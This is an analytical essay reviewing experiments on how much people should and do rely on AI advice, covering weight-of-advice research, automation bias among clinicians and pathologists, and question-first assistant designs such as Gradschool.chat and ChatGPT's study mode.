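When independent advice is as accurate as a person's own numerical estimate, it deserves a weight of 0.5, meaning the person should move halfway towards it. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards advisers with a neutral description, and 48% towards advisers who sounded good, so even advisers who sounded better than the participant got slightly less than equal weight.

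The right weight for advice rises quickly as the adviser improves. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) give the example of a judge whose error variance is three times the adviser's. The right weight for the advice is then 0.75. The table extends their calculation. "Error left" is the error variance of the final estimate as a share of the error variance of the person's unaided estimate.

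| AI's error variance, compared with the person's | Best weight | Error left at best weight | Error left at weight 0.3 | Error left after copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as large | 0.25 | 75% | 76% | 300% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 100% |
| One third | 0.75 | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| One ninth | 0.9 | 10% | 50% | 11% |

With a good adviser, copying the answer is nearly the best policy and far better than moving the typical 30% of the way towards it. Copying becomes the better of the two once the AI's error variance falls below about 54% of the person's. With a poor adviser, the typical weight is about right and copying is far worse. Small misjudgements of relative ability do little damage. Even someone who overrated their own relative ability threefold with the adviser in the third row would give the advice a weight of 0.5 and still remove two thirds of the error.

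The table assumes that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent. Shared errors reduce the benefit of combining the two estimates, but when the AI is clearly better, they are a reason to follow it more, because the person's estimate adds little. If the errors in the third row had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate would be about 0.94.

People seem to give advice too little weight even when they know how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. For each judgement, the researchers calculated the best use of everything the person knew. People gave better advisers more weight, but they overweighted their own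 judgements, and they fell furthest short of the best use of advice when the adviser was better. Telling them in advance how accurate they and the adviser were did not solve the problem. One common explanation is that people anchor on their own first estimate, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists among several possible mechanisms. Researchers have therefore used anchoring to explain both why people move too far towards advice and why they don't move far enough.

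Collins thinks that people make the same mistake with AI. In data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust a statistical model's forecasts by up to 10 points did about as well as the model, but people who could change ten of its forecasts made them worse. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result supports the argument less than it appears to, because a team can also do badly when a capable person follows a weak AI.

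The 30% figure may not carry over to chatbots, for two reasons. First, people in the advice experiments commit to a number before they see the advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot has often committed to nothing. This may explain much of the contrast with Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed 80% of wrong answers. Second, the figure is an average over people who respond to advice very differently. Bednarik and Schultze report that in earlier experiments judges either kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's in close to half of all cases. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three copy it, the mean weight on advice is 0.3, but three in ten have done what critics of AI worry about.

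*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends discounting advice on the grounds that participants also have to live outside the laboratory, where being too trusting can turn out very badly. That may be true, but if following advice closely and discounting it heavily both count as sensible, no behaviour could count against the view. It needs a standard by which some responses to advice would be mistakes.

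Moving towards advice can also improve a person's answer without improving their sense of how reliable that answer is. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, agree that people would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight, but find that advice can make overconfidence worse. Shaw and Nave's participants may have had good reason to follow the chatbot and still have been too confident in their answers.

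### Following too often and following the wrong answers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose such a standard for choices between options. They begin with an apparent contradiction in the research. When a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers trace the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong AI answers, which they call over-reliance.

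The solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from which answers they follow. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the AI is right on 60 and the person on 40. The first person followed the AI 65 times and got 65 answers right. With perfect discernment, someone who followed it equally often would have taken all 60 of its right answers and only 5 wrong ones, scoring 95. The first person therefore lost 5 right answers by following the AI slightly too often and 30 by following the wrong answers. The stubborn person followed the AI only 24 times and scored 56. Perfect discernment would have raised that score to 64, so this person lost 36 right answers by following the AI too rarely and 8 through poor discernment. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They express each as a share of the most that anyone could gain over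 always following the AI or never following it, whichever scores higher.

A perfect score of 100 is realistic only if people can tell from the available information which answers are right. If nothing distinguishes the AI's good answers from its bad ones, the best strategy is to follow it every time, which scores 60, and any attempt at independent judgement lowers the expected score. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both an optimistic and a cautious version of the best achievable score.

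They then re-analysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was consistently better at it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the human judgements, so following the AI every time was close to the best policy. These results support the view that people's overall willingness to follow AI is often reasonable. They also suggest that telling people to trust AI less would do little good, because people lack a way to know when it is wrong.

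### When checking is worth the effort

One way to find out is to check, and checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh that effort, not always consciously, against what they stand to gain. People rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, for example, because a mistake would be embarrassing and reading one line takes a second. The account amounts to a simple rule. A check is worthwhile if its cost is less than

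chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check corrects it × value of a right answer

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check corrects 90% of its errors. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth less than a fifth of a cent, which is too little to justify spending a minute on it.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. People accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, where they could see the answer for themselves. On the hardest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's proposed path was highlighted, which let them see whether it went through a wall.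 Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and did not have this effect. In another study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Nobody followed the AI's path when it turned blue after crossing a wall, although that group had only 15 people.

People who had given up thinking would not have responded to effort and rewards in this way. Shaw and Nave's third experiment fits this pattern, since pay and feedback made people follow fewer wrong answers. But it also includes the result that is hardest for the account to explain. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes a couple of seconds, yet people who earned 20 cents for each right answer still followed the chatbot's wrong ones 58% of the time. Shaw and Nave stress that a faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without time limits and rewards. A defender can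 say that people don't know beforehand that a check will be quick, and see no need for one when an answer looks obviously right. That is plausible, but it means that people act on their own estimates of the effort, which can be badly wrong. Unless researchers ask people how hard they expect a check to be, a test of this kind can't show that the account is false.

### How accurate the AI has to be

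Wharton Executive Education summed up Shaw and Nave's first experiment by saying that the danger was not AI but "deference to AI". Whether deference did more harm than good depends on how often the AI is right. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the 25-point gain from its right answers and the 15-point loss from its wrong ones balance when

p × 25 = (1 − p) × 15, which gives p = 15/40 = 37.5%

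Access helps on average if the AI is right more often than that. If people behaved the same way, the average gain would rise from 5 points at the 50% accuracy the researchers set to 23 points at 95%.

The 37.5% figure applies only to those people and those puzzles. The same calculation gives quite different results for other groups. The last row of the table uses the estimates for Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment.

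| | Right without AI | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42% | 26 points | 12 points | 31% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 46% | 25 points | 15 points | 37.5% |
| Puzzles, third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 17 points | 19 points | 53% |
| Student results (estimated) | 62% | 11 points | 19 points | 63% |

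People who are often right on their own have less to gain from a good AI and more to lose from a bad one, so they need a more accurate AI to benefit. Someone who copied the AI on randomly chosen questions would break even if it was exactly as accurate as they were. The puzzle-solvers broke even with an AI less accurate than they were because, unlike the people predicting student results, they followed its right answers somewhat more often than its wrong ones.

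The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, although they may check less as it improves. It leaves out time saved and skills lost, and it counts every mistake equally. If a mistake the AI causes does five times as much harm as one it prevents, the break-even for the first experiment rises from 37.5% to 75%.

### Seeded errors and everyday harm

In a seeded-error test, researchers deliberately make some of the AI's suggestions wrong. They need many wrong suggestions to measure anything, so they use error rates that few people would tolerate in a product. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions was almost always wrong. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces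 was real or AI-made, and gave them guidance that was right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Among people who believed the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. This shows that a favourable opinion of AI can make people vulnerable to a useless system, but not how much harm they would suffer from a system that deserved that opinion.

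These tests can show what people do when an AI is wrong, but everyday harm also depends on how often it is wrong. If an AI is wrong half the time and people follow 80% of its errors, they accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 questions. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they accept 4. Laboratory studies may understate harm in other respects. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who get fewer answers right on their own than experts do and so have fewer right answers that a wrong suggestion could change.

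Critics reply that rare errors are harder to catch, because a person who has seen 50 good answers in a row stops checking. Experiments with feedback by Jones and colleagues suggest this, since an AI that had always been right persuaded people far more often than one that had always been wrong. But even if people followed every error of the AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would accept 5 wrong answers in 100 instead of 40. For the total harm to be as large, each of those errors would have to do eight times as much damage.

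Some errors do at least that much damage. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, and warn that an incorrect suggestion about someone's health could lead to unsafe treatment. They also point out that many organisations may buy the same system and so fail together. Suppose two doctors each miss 5% of tumours. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same tumour once in 400 cases. If both follow one AI that misses 5%, they both miss it once in 20, so the second opinion adds nothing. Each doctor may be sensible to follow the AI, but patients still lose a safeguard. Accounts of what is rational for one person, including Collins's, don't deal with this problem.

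The AI models of 2026 strengthen both sides of the argument. They solve puzzles like the bat and ball almost every time, far above any break-even figure in the table, so people who follow them on such questions will nearly always gain. On difficult questions, where people alone do badly, even a less accurate model can be worth following. But good experience on easy questions gives people a reason to stop checking, and a few companies' models now answer questions for a large share of the world's users, so a single flaw can mislead very many people at once. The remaining errors are also likely to be hard for users to spot. For example, all three recent models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried failed the film question, and few people could check the answer without watching the film.

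## The view that assistants should ask before they answer

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with a right answer, such as the price of a ball or the way out of a maze. Many decisions have no right answer. Suppose a hospital two hours away offers a nurse a job as a ward manager, for 15% more pay. An AI system may have information about what ward managers earn and how they spend their week, but not about her father's illness or how much she would miss working with patients. Supporters of question-based assistance, in which the AI asks the user questions before or instead of answering, conclude that an assistant should find out such things before it recommends anything. For some decisions, they think it should not recommend anything at all.

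She could have mentioned her father's illness in her first message, and she might then have gotten a good recommendation without any questions. But she may not yet know how she would weigh time with her father against the chance to lead a team, and an AI can't look up a preference she hasn't formed. The case for asking questions is strongest here, because putting an answer into words may be how she forms that preference.

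### From teaching to decision support

The method is much older than computers. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks people what courage or justice is and keeps questioning them until they see that their definition fails. Tutors who use the method today ask targeted questions instead of explaining, on the theory that pupils understand an idea better if they work it out themselves. But a tutor usually knows the answer and steers the pupil towards it, while nobody knows in advance what the nurse should do.

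People with a hard career choice often talk to a colleague or an expert, who helps them explore the choice and leaves the decision to them. Newcomers to a profession may have nobody to ask. Language models can hold this kind of conversation with anyone, so *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) proposes assistants that mainly ask questions, guided by expert knowledge of the subject.

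In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Miller (2023) makes a different argument, which also covers decisions with a right answer. Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, but no verdict. Most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller objects that people fixate on the recommendation, and that those who disagree with it get little help because the software explains only why its own choice is right. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, though the names alone would have biased most people against it.

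*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes finished solutions, which users accept, reject or edit, from help with the steps by which users reach their own solution. Microsoft's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* calls for AI that acts as a "thought partner" and sometimes as a provocateur. These proposals share an objection to handing people an answer, but they lead to quite different designs.

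### Five designs and one job offer

In the simplest design, the assistant only asks questions. Litt (2023) made an early case for this in a conversation with ChatGPT, arguing that even fairly standard questions can lead to good ideas, because responding to someone is easier than guiding one's own thinking. Park and colleagues built a version for an experiment, with instructions to react in fewer than four words, ask one open question, and give no advice. If the nurse wrote that she couldn't decide, it might reply, "I see. What do you value most in your job now?" If she said it was the time with patients, it might reply, "Got it. How would you feel about having less of it?" The assistant would have given her no new information, but she would have moved from thinking about pay to thinking about patients. Such questions can be too vague to answer or drift away from the decision, as some participants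 complained.

Informed inquiry, the design Park and colleagues favour, combines questions with some expert information. They gave the chatbot a page of consultants' notes on how work and family life affect each other, and told it to reply in two or three sentences and end with one open question. The nurse might read, "Ward managers usually spend much of the week on rosters, budgets and staff problems. Some enjoy this and others miss the bedside. Which parts of your present week would you least like to lose?" This question is easier to answer than the ones above because the nurse can see the reason for it. It also raises something that a nurse who has never managed a ward might not have considered.

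Von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, likewise argue that questions need to draw on knowledge of the field. They built ArtBot, a chatbot for discussing paintings. It might ask whether a viewer's interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution, instead of asking "Why?" They suspect that generic questions would have prompted less reflection, but they did not test this.

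An AI can also turn an explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues applied this to arguments about divisive political topics. One argument, reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain ended up repealing a 2010 equality bill. The system asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. Suppose the nurse writes, "My friend became a ward manager and hated it, so I would hate it." The AI could explain that one person's experience is too little evidence, or it could ask, "If your friend hated managing a ward, does it follow that you would?" The system has already judged the argument weak, so the question is a hint. It can expose a bad reason for declining the job, but it can't help her decide what she wants.

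*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ExtendAI, a system that helped people choose investment funds by asking for their reasoning first and building on it. Users wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and the AI returned the same text with comments inserted in bold. The researchers told it to respond to every point and not to recommend particular funds, although it occasionally recommended them anyway in early trials. The nurse might write, "I'll accept, because the pay is better and I can drive home at weekends." After "better" the AI could insert, "The rise is before tax, and you may need to rent a second flat." After "weekends" it could add, "Check how often ward managers there work on Saturdays."

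Reicherts and colleagues identify three difficulties with this kind of help. Specific advice is easier to act on, but leaves people less to think through for themselves. Comments have to be new to be useful, yet people tend to ignore those that don't fit their own thinking. Early advice can act as an anchor, but if it comes after people have worked out a full plan, they may be unwilling to change it. Some participants treated the comments mainly as confirmation, and one admitted looking for sentences that supported the plan. An assistant that starts from the user's reasoning can therefore strengthen a mistake the user has already made.

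Miller's design, called evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against whatever option the user wants to examine. It follows the way people explain something puzzling. They think of possible causes, look for evidence on each, settle on the most likely and revise that choice if new evidence turns up. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven, without showing which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way.

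Miller emphasises evidence against an option because of Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Miller therefore wants software to help people test their intuition rather than suppress it, because intuition often gives experts their best options.

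If the nurse told such a tool that she was inclined to accept the job, it might respond that the pay is higher and that she has wanted to lead a team for years, but that the last two managers left within a year. She could then ask for the same analysis of staying, or of accepting with a later start date. But Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help people work out what they value, so it could not tell her how much the managers' departures should matter to her. The design suits a diagnosis better than a job offer, even though the general case for asking questions first is strongest for decisions like hers.

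Evaluative AI also differs from cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they accept AI output, for example by asking for their own answer first. Miller compares such functions to a Bluster who pauses before giving an opinion, because people still get a recommendation and an explanation of only that option.

### How Gradschool.chat chooses between probing and answering

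Most real conversations mix factual questions with questions about what to do, so an assistant needs a way to tell them apart. Park and colleagues built one for Gradschool.chat, which they opened to the public in November 2023 to help prospective graduate students think about their research interests and whether to apply to a particular professor. Each of its eight chatbots drew on a professor's publications and web pages, and on answers to six questions about supervision that GPT-4 had drafted and the professor had approved.

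The language model follows a separate instruction to sort each incoming message into one or more of three categories: information about the student, a question about the professor, or anything else. For example, "I study how teenagers share rumours online" is information about the student, and "What has she published lately?" is a question about the professor.

The chatbot uses the probing mode for information about the student. It asks about the student's interests, experience and skills, choosing questions that the professor might ask. Once it knows enough, it explains the high standards the work must meet and assures the student that they can meet them, which the researchers call wise feedback. In the answering mode, the chatbot replies to questions about the professor and recommends relevant papers. It is instructed not to say whether a student would be a good fit. In both modes, it ends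 with a question.

A second chatbot checks sensitive facts. In one example, the main chatbot advised a student to contact a professor, and the second corrected it because the professor wanted applicants to read a web page first. Despite this check, one professor withdrew, partly because the system had made up an email address. With informed inquiry, users aren't given a verdict, but they still depend on the information that comes with the questions.

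The sorting rule sorts messages by topic, which is only a rough guide to whether it would help for the assistant to ask a question first. "Does she take students who work part-time?" needs a plain answer. "Would I be happy in her group?" is also about the professor, but the answer depends mostly on the student. A rule that fit the argument for asking would sort messages by whether the answer depends on the user, which is harder for a language model to judge.

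### Objections and replies

Answering an assistant's questions before getting its advice takes time. Investors in the study by Reicherts and colleagues spent about twice as long on a decision with ExtendAI as with direct recommendations, and some found typing out their reasons annoying. Supporters reply that the effort is worthwhile for some decisions. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly important choices where a person is accountable and has time to explore, but accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations because they are easier.

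The reasoning about when to check an AI's answer also applies to asking questions first. Suppose ten minutes of questions have a 1% chance of saving someone from a mistake. If the mistake is taking a job that would cost the nurse $5,000 to leave, the questions are worth $50 to her. If it is buying a disappointing $10 restaurant meal, they are worth 10 cents. Always asking first would therefore waste a lot of time on small decisions.

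Many users also came for an answer. One Gradschool.chat user who wanted to know whether a professor's interests were a good fit wrote, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" In about two thirds of the conversations, users said nothing about their own interests or experience. Park and colleagues attribute this to habits learned from other chatbots. That may be part of the explanation, but it is also reasonable to ask a chatbot what a professor has published. Von Davier and colleagues met the same resistance from ArtBot users who wanted a curator's interpretation, and people who already knew a subject well sometimes found the questions condescending. Von Davier and colleagues suggest adapting the questions to the user's expertise. A simpler remedy would be to answer factual questions directly and let people choose whether to be questioned about the rest.

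Withholding an answer can also be paternalistic. If an assistant has information that two ward managers have left within a year but asks the nurse, "What do you know about staff turnover there?", it makes her guess at something it could tell her. Informed inquiry and evaluative AI largely avoid this problem because they share information and withhold only the verdict. But a verdict can be information too. If a very accurate system rates melanoma as by far the most likely diagnosis, a doctor who sees three highlighted options without probabilities is missing useful evidence. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that evidence without a recommendation improved decisions overall but slightly increased under-reliance. The better AI systems become at questions with right answers, the more users lose when those answers are withheld. The case for asking the nurse about her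 father is just as strong, because improving a model's accuracy would not reveal what she wants.

A harder objection to answer is that a question can steer a person as surely as a suggestion can. The Decision Lab's *Why There's No Such Thing as "Just Asking Questions"* points out that people may answer two survey questions quite differently even when both ask for the same information. An assistant could ask the nurse, "What would you regret if you turned this down?" or "What would you miss if you left?" Neither question recommends anything, but the first brings to mind reasons to leave and the second reasons to stay. A question beginning "does it follow that" practically invites the answer no. Von Davier and colleagues deliberately had their other system, Privy, phrase its privacy advice as questions. One asked how a designer could encourage users to review their sharing settings regularly,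 which assumes that the designer should.

Park and colleagues even relied on this kind of influence when they based Gradschool.chat's questions on "saying-is-believing", in which people become more convinced of an idea by arguing for it in their own words. The wise feedback has a similar problem, because the chatbot is instructed to assure students that they have the necessary skills, which it has little means of checking. People can discount a recommendation because they know it came from a machine, but a reason they gave themselves is harder to discount, even if a leading question prompted it. Designers can reduce the danger by asking about both sides or, as Miller proposes, by letting users choose which options to examine, but someone still has to decide which facts to mention and what to ask first.

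### The study modes that companies offer

AI companies have adopted question-based assistance mainly for students. Anthropic introduced a Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step* compares it with the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that July. OpenAI says study mode asks guiding questions suited to a student's goal and level, to help students "learn something — not just finish something" (quoted in Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported at the launch that if a student asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn.

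At first, study mode was only a set of instructions given to the ordinary model. OpenAI warned in *Introducing study mode* that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, describes a mixture of questions, step-by-step explanations and checks of understanding, which is closer to informed inquiry than to pure questioning. Users have to turn the mode on. Google has a similar feature called Guided Learning. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced in November that Google was extending it to Search and Google Classroom to foster critical thinking.

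These products follow the tutoring model, in which the AI usually has the answer but withholds it so that the student will learn. Even if they work well, that is little evidence that questions help people with decisions that depend on their own values. That claim needs evidence from people making such decisions.

### What would count against asking first

The most direct evidence would come from following people after real choices. Researchers could randomly assign people with job offers to receive either questions or a recommendation, then ask a year later whether they were glad of their decision. If both groups were equally satisfied, the questions would have taken extra time without any benefit. Counting the reasons people mention during the conversation is not enough to show whether questions help, because someone can give six reasons for a choice they later regret.

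Another test would compare a long conversation with a short form covering salary, family circumstances and priorities. If an AI's recommendation based on the form matched what people chose after the conversation, the questions would mainly be a slow way to collect facts, and there would be little support for the claim that they help people form their preferences.

Researchers could test whether an assistant's questions steer people by giving one group questions that lean towards accepting an offer and another group questions that lean towards declining it. Two more groups would get plain recommendations to accept or to decline. If the questions pushed people's choices as far apart as the recommendations did, asking would offer no protection against undue influence. If people were also less likely to notice the influence of the questions, they would be safer with an assistant that made open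 recommendations.

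## Whether a wrong suggestion overturns a sound judgement

Withholding the AI's answer makes most sense if seeing it too early can undo a judgement that was already sound. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are a weak test of this, because people working alone got more than half of them wrong and so often had no sound judgement to lose. Professionals have more sound judgements to lose, but they may also be better at noticing when a suggestion is wrong.

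### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

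The AI was a working system whose errors were real, not planted. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the test images came from other collections. It was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial overestimates and underestimates on the rest. The screen also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed example images meant to explain its estimates.

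The experts were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Their confidence also rose, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true figure, 25% being the share of tumour cells that one common sequencing method requires. In 67 of the 560 second-round estimates, an expert had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these changes, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 29 turned a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers give the 38, about 7% of all the second-round estimates, as the rate of automation bias. An older review of medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

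The experts' estimates therefore got closer to the truth on average, while their moves to the AI's side of the line did slightly more harm than good. Both can happen because most changes to an estimate don't affect the decision. An expert who moves from 70% to 55% when the truth is 50% is much more accurate but still calls the sample good enough. One who moves from 23% to 27% barely changes the estimate but reverses the decision. The count leaves out experts who crossed the line away from the AI, so it doesn't show the overall change in the number of right decisions.

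The 7% is also not comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed, because the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates. The strict rate of over-reliance would be a share of only those estimates where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. That rate would be higher, but Rosbach and colleagues do not report it.

The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Experts who estimate the same image twice by eye will often give two different figures, and some will cross the 25% line by chance. If an expert crossed to the wrong side and the AI was also wrong, the change counted as automation bias. No group repeated the task without the AI, so nobody knows how many experts would have changed their answers anyway. Without such a group, the study also can't rule out that practice accounts for some of the gain in accuracy.

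### What the averaging model proves

Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence with the regression described earlier, which models the final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the AI's estimate seemed to count nearly as much as the expert's own. They conclude that the AI's estimates anchored the experts.

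The regression supports a weaker conclusion, because it can give the AI's estimates a positive coefficient even when they had no influence on the expert. If an expert ignores the AI and estimates every image afresh, the new estimates will be high for images with many tumour cells and low for images with few. The AI's estimates will follow the same pattern because it is counting the same cells. If the AI's estimates and the expert's first estimates are equally accurate, all the errors are independent and the images vary widely, the coefficients for both sets of estimates will be close to 0.5.

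In practice, an expert probably makes similar mistakes on both looks, for instance by overcounting large cells, and this raises the coefficient of the first estimate and lowers the AI's. The 0.44 therefore reflects, in unknown proportions, both the AI's real influence and the tendency of the AI and the expert to be close to the same true value. The fall in error is better evidence that the experts used the AI, since second estimates made without help should have been about as inaccurate as the first ones, apart from any effect of practice.

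The same problem affects a further analysis, which divided the estimates by the quality of the advice. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the experts could partly tell good advice from bad but could not disregard the bad advice completely. But an AI estimate that is close to the truth will also be close to most later estimates of the same image, including those of experts who never saw the AI's estimate. A group who did the second round without the AI would have given the researchers a baseline to subtract.

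Even if the true weight were 0.44, that alone would not show anchoring, because independent advice that is as accurate as an expert's own estimate deserves slightly more weight than that. The experts could also look at the cells the AI had marked, so some may have changed their estimates because they noticed something in the image.

The results on time pressure fit advice-taking at least as well as anchoring. With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts working alone were less accurate when hurried, so it was reasonable for hurried experts to give the AI more weight. Röseler and colleagues, by contrast, found that hurrying people did not strengthen ordinary anchoring. There were 19 overturned judgements both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without,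 which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With so few cases and such widely spread errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Other professionals

In four other experiments, clinicians kept their own answers too often when the AI was right, and fairly rarely gave them up when it was wrong. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues reanalysed these experiments in *Under what influence*. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then gave a final one. The researchers count 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four groups they describe add up to 314 people. About four fifths of the decisions come from the endoscopy study. Most of the AI systems were simulated, with accuracy set by the experimenters.

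Campagner and colleagues compare the outcomes as odds ratios. The first ratio in the table compares mistaken switches with correct stays, so a value below 1 means that clinicians who were right usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The second compares mistaken stays with correct switches, so a value above 1 means that clinicians who were wrong usually kept their answer when the AI was right. They call this second tendency self-anchoring.

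| | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Mistaken switches against correct stays | Mistaken stays against correct switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

The ratios imply that clinicians gave up roughly one in six of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but kept about two thirds of their wrong answers when the AI was right. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the puzzles.

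Whether people were wrong to keep their own answer depends on how accurate the AI was. The radiologists who read the knee scans almost never switched, and Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to make them more aware of what the technology can do. But these radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80%, so following it every time would have gained them only one percentage point. To gain more, they would have had to know which of its answers to follow. The clinicians who read heart traces had much more to gain, since they were right 56% of the time alone and their AI 70%. They accepted its corrections about half the time. Novices and people with low initial scores who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about one case in four, always to agree with the AI. This served them well, since their reliance matched the AI's accuracy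 better than chance would predict.

Tutors also resisted AI advice, but did not benefit from doing so. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Good praise, for example, mentions the student's effort and is more specific than "good job". After going through the guidelines, everyone judged 20 replies without AI and 80 with GPT-4 labels, which were right 80% of the time.

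| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 18% | 11% |

The figures with AI are averages over four ways of presenting its labels. The tutors avoided more of the AI's errors but rejected more of its right answers, and because it was right four times out of five, they lost more correct answers than they gained. Both groups did worse than someone who always followed the AI would have. The 70% and 80% error rates overstate the AI's influence. Without the AI, both groups were already wrong on slightly more than half of the replies it misjudged, so its wrong labels added about 18 points to the tutors' error rate on those replies and 26 to the crowd workers'.

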